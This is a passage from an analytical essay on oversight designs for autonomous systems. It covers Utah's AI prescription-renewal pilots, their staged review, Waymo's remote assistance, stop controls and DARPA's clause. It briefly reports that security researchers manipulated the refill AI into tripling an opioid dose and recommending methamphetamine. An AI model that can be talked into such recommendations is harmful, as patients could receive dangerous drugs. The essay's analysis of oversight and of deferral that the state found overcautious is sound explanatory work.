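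Deleting a hospital's records is different, because the deletion can usually wait and may be impossible to undo. The software should therefore cancel the deletion if nobody responds. But software that acts only after somebody responds is an ordinary human-in-the-loop system, even if the on-screen button is labelled a veto.

### Limits set in advance

People can also decide beforehand where software may act alone. Engineers call the conditions in which a driverless car may do so its *operational design domain*, which might include certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. Utah has applied the same idea to medicine. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic, under an agreement that relaxes some state rules for a trial.

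The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's software to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The software may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs, which reduced the list to 191 common medicines.

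Patients have to prove their identity and photograph the bottle or label. The software then looks for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It refers the case to a doctor if it finds conflicting information or a possible complication. A patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor, so the system does not rely entirely on the AI to notice a problem.

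A fixed list is useful because a separate program can check it and block a drug the list doesn't allow, even if a user persuades the language model to recommend that drug. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The state acknowledged possible weaknesses in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but replied that "hard stops" prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs.

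The list gives patients less protection from the drugs on it. Levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both require blood tests for safe use. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine noted that public documents do not show that the system has access to patients' test results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The software is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the right tests, but a patient may remember having a test without knowing the result was bad.

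Applying some limits also requires judgement. A newer Utah pilot, run by the company Nolla Health, lets AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels but excludes severe acne. If the software decides from photographs whether acne is severe, it could mistake a severe case for a milder one and prescribe to a patient the limit was meant to exclude.

### Autonomy in stages

Both Utah pilots start with a doctor in the loop and reduce the checking as results come in. The acne figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

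| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla Health's acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| Doctors review each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Doctors review a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | A weekly sample |

The second stage already takes the doctor out of the loop, since the pharmacy receives the prescription before a doctor reads it. A review the next day is still useful because a doctor can phone the patient after they have taken one wrong tablet instead of thirty.

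Doctronic's first stage has lasted longer than expected from these numbers. Deseret News (2026) reported that the system must first complete 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, or at least 2,250 in total. This is a sensible change, since 250 successful renewals of blood-pressure tablets would be little evidence that the system can renew antidepressants safely. From January to September patients made 2,317 requests, but the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. If only completed renewals count, the company had reached at most slightly more than a quarter of the minimum.

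The staging also helped the state defend the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop, and that the board's chairman said they had learned of it from the news. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, were overseeing it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The state will no longer be able to give that answer once the software starts to issue prescriptions alone.

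Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. One of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations.

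The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor's opinion could raise it but not lower it. If both doctors had needed to approve, it could not have exceeded 91%. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, so the state has since arranged an outside review.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, doctors flagged safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, which numbered fewer than 600, they made up more than 2% of the total. The company has reported no adverse events. But doctors were checking the prescriptions before patients received them, so the absence of harm is partly due to those checks and does not show what would have happened without them.

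The AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases and passed them to a doctor. Doctors thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more, but the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget.

Chow's rule supports the state here. With a threshold of 13%, software should refer a case it has a 20% chance of getting wrong, even though it would get four out of five such cases right. A good deferral rule therefore produces many referrals that look unnecessary afterwards. Before relaxing the rule, Doctronic would need to know how much harm comes from a wrong renewal and how much comes from waiting for a doctor.

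The plan for these reviews lists what to measure, such as agreement with doctors and successful delivery to the pharmacy, but sets no score that the AI must reach to advance, so completing 250 cases doesn't show that it has met a standard. Even if doctors found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 renewals without a serious mistake, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

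Checking a sample is a much weaker way to catch individual errors. Suppose that one renewal in 500 is seriously wrong, so 10,000 renewals include about 20 bad ones. Doctors who check a random 10% will find two on average, with a 14% chance of finding none. If they check 5%, the chance of finding none is 37%. An audit can show that a system has got worse, but it leaves most of the affected patients unidentified unless the first discovery leads to a wider search.

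Reviewers are more likely to catch mistakes if they also check every case in which the software was unsure. They still need the random sample to find mistakes the software was confident about.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi that meets a blocked road can send a request for guidance to a person in an office. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Together the agents worked about 11,800 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they were never idle.

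Such a ratio is possible only because the cars seldom need help. It is a large-scale example of fan-out, the number of machines one person can manage. The agents do not drive the cars. A car might send them a query about whether a lane is closed, and it can reject the answer, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Some American staff can command a stopped car to move forward at two miles per hour to leave a traffic lane, but Waymo said they had done so only in training.

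The main weakness, which averages don't show, is that many cars may need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some requested confirmation from an agent. The requests arrived faster than the agents could answer, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. If all 3,000 cars requested help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about 21 minutes.

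Waymo later changed its software so that the cars would need fewer confirmations. Hiring more agents would also have helped, though most of them would have had nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Outsiders know little about how much the industry depends on this help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Tesla and Zoox, how often people intervened and how long the connection took. Senator Markey's office (2026) described a "stunning lack of transparency" and wide differences in response times and operators' qualifications. A company could call its cars fully autonomous even if they needed help every few miles, so the number of requests per mile and what happens when nobody answers would be more informative than the label.

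### Stopping a system that is already running

With a stop control, the machine makes every decision until somebody stops it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can cut off the output of a model running on OpenAI's computers within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Here people supervise the software by being able to halt it. Nobody has to read each action, so one person can be responsible for software that takes thousands of them. However, the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order to stop. An AI agent that takes one action per second would take 35 actions after the order, but 3,600 before it if people took an hour to notice the problem. Better monitoring would therefore usually prevent more unwanted actions than a faster switch.

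Stopping a system also does not undo what it has already done. If an agent has sent an email or started a program on another computer, cutting off the agent's output does not recall the email or end the program. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a taxi stops on a railway crossing. At the outpost, switching off the triage software would leave the soldiers without instructions, so the medic would need a simpler method ready, such as sending them to whoever is bleeding most heavily.

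### Which designs would DARPA's clause exclude?

The test in the In the Moment clause is whether a system needs a person to make a difficult decision, so it helps to ask what happens if nobody responds. Each system in the table is assumed to be deciding something difficult in DARPA's sense, such as who gets the last two units of blood.

| Design | If nobody responds | Under DARPA's clause |
|---|---|---|
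| Deferral that waits for an answer | The hardest cases stay undecided | Excluded |
| Deferral with a deadline | The software decides the case itself | Allowed |
| Veto with a time limit | The software acts | Allowed |
| Operating limits | The software acts within them | Allowed, unless it sends difficult cases to a person |
| Remote help on request | The machine waits, or continues cautiously | Excluded if it has to wait |
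| Stop control | The software continues | Allowed |
| Audits of samples | The software continues | Allowed |
| Autonomy in stages | Early decisions wait; later ones do not | Depends on why the early stages need approval |

Intervention counts as "allowed" only if the results are acceptable without the person. A veto would fail this test if the software's designers were counting on the medic to cancel a third of its orders.

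Staged autonomy is the hardest design to classify. The software requires doctors if it still depends on their corrections, but it does not strictly require them if it can already make the decisions and they approve them only until there is enough evidence. Utah's first stage combines testing with operational use, because the doctors' reviews both measure the AI's performance and protect real patients. DARPA's clause would treat these two roles differently, because a doctor who only grades recommendations does not make the decision, while one who changes a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy does.

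Waymo's taxis and Doctronic's renewals are not good examples of what DARPA meant by difficult, because experts would usually agree about whether a lane is closed or a blood test is overdue, even when traffic is complicated or a renewal is risky. The clause would let a system refer questions like these to a person.

Software that defers to a human only until a deadline comes closest to satisfying both DARPA and a cautious hospital. It could ask a distant surgeon about the two units of blood, wait thirty seconds and then follow its own ranking if she had not replied. During evaluation, testers would leave every request unanswered and measure how the software handled the hardest cases alone. In the field, the surgeon could answer whenever the radio worked.
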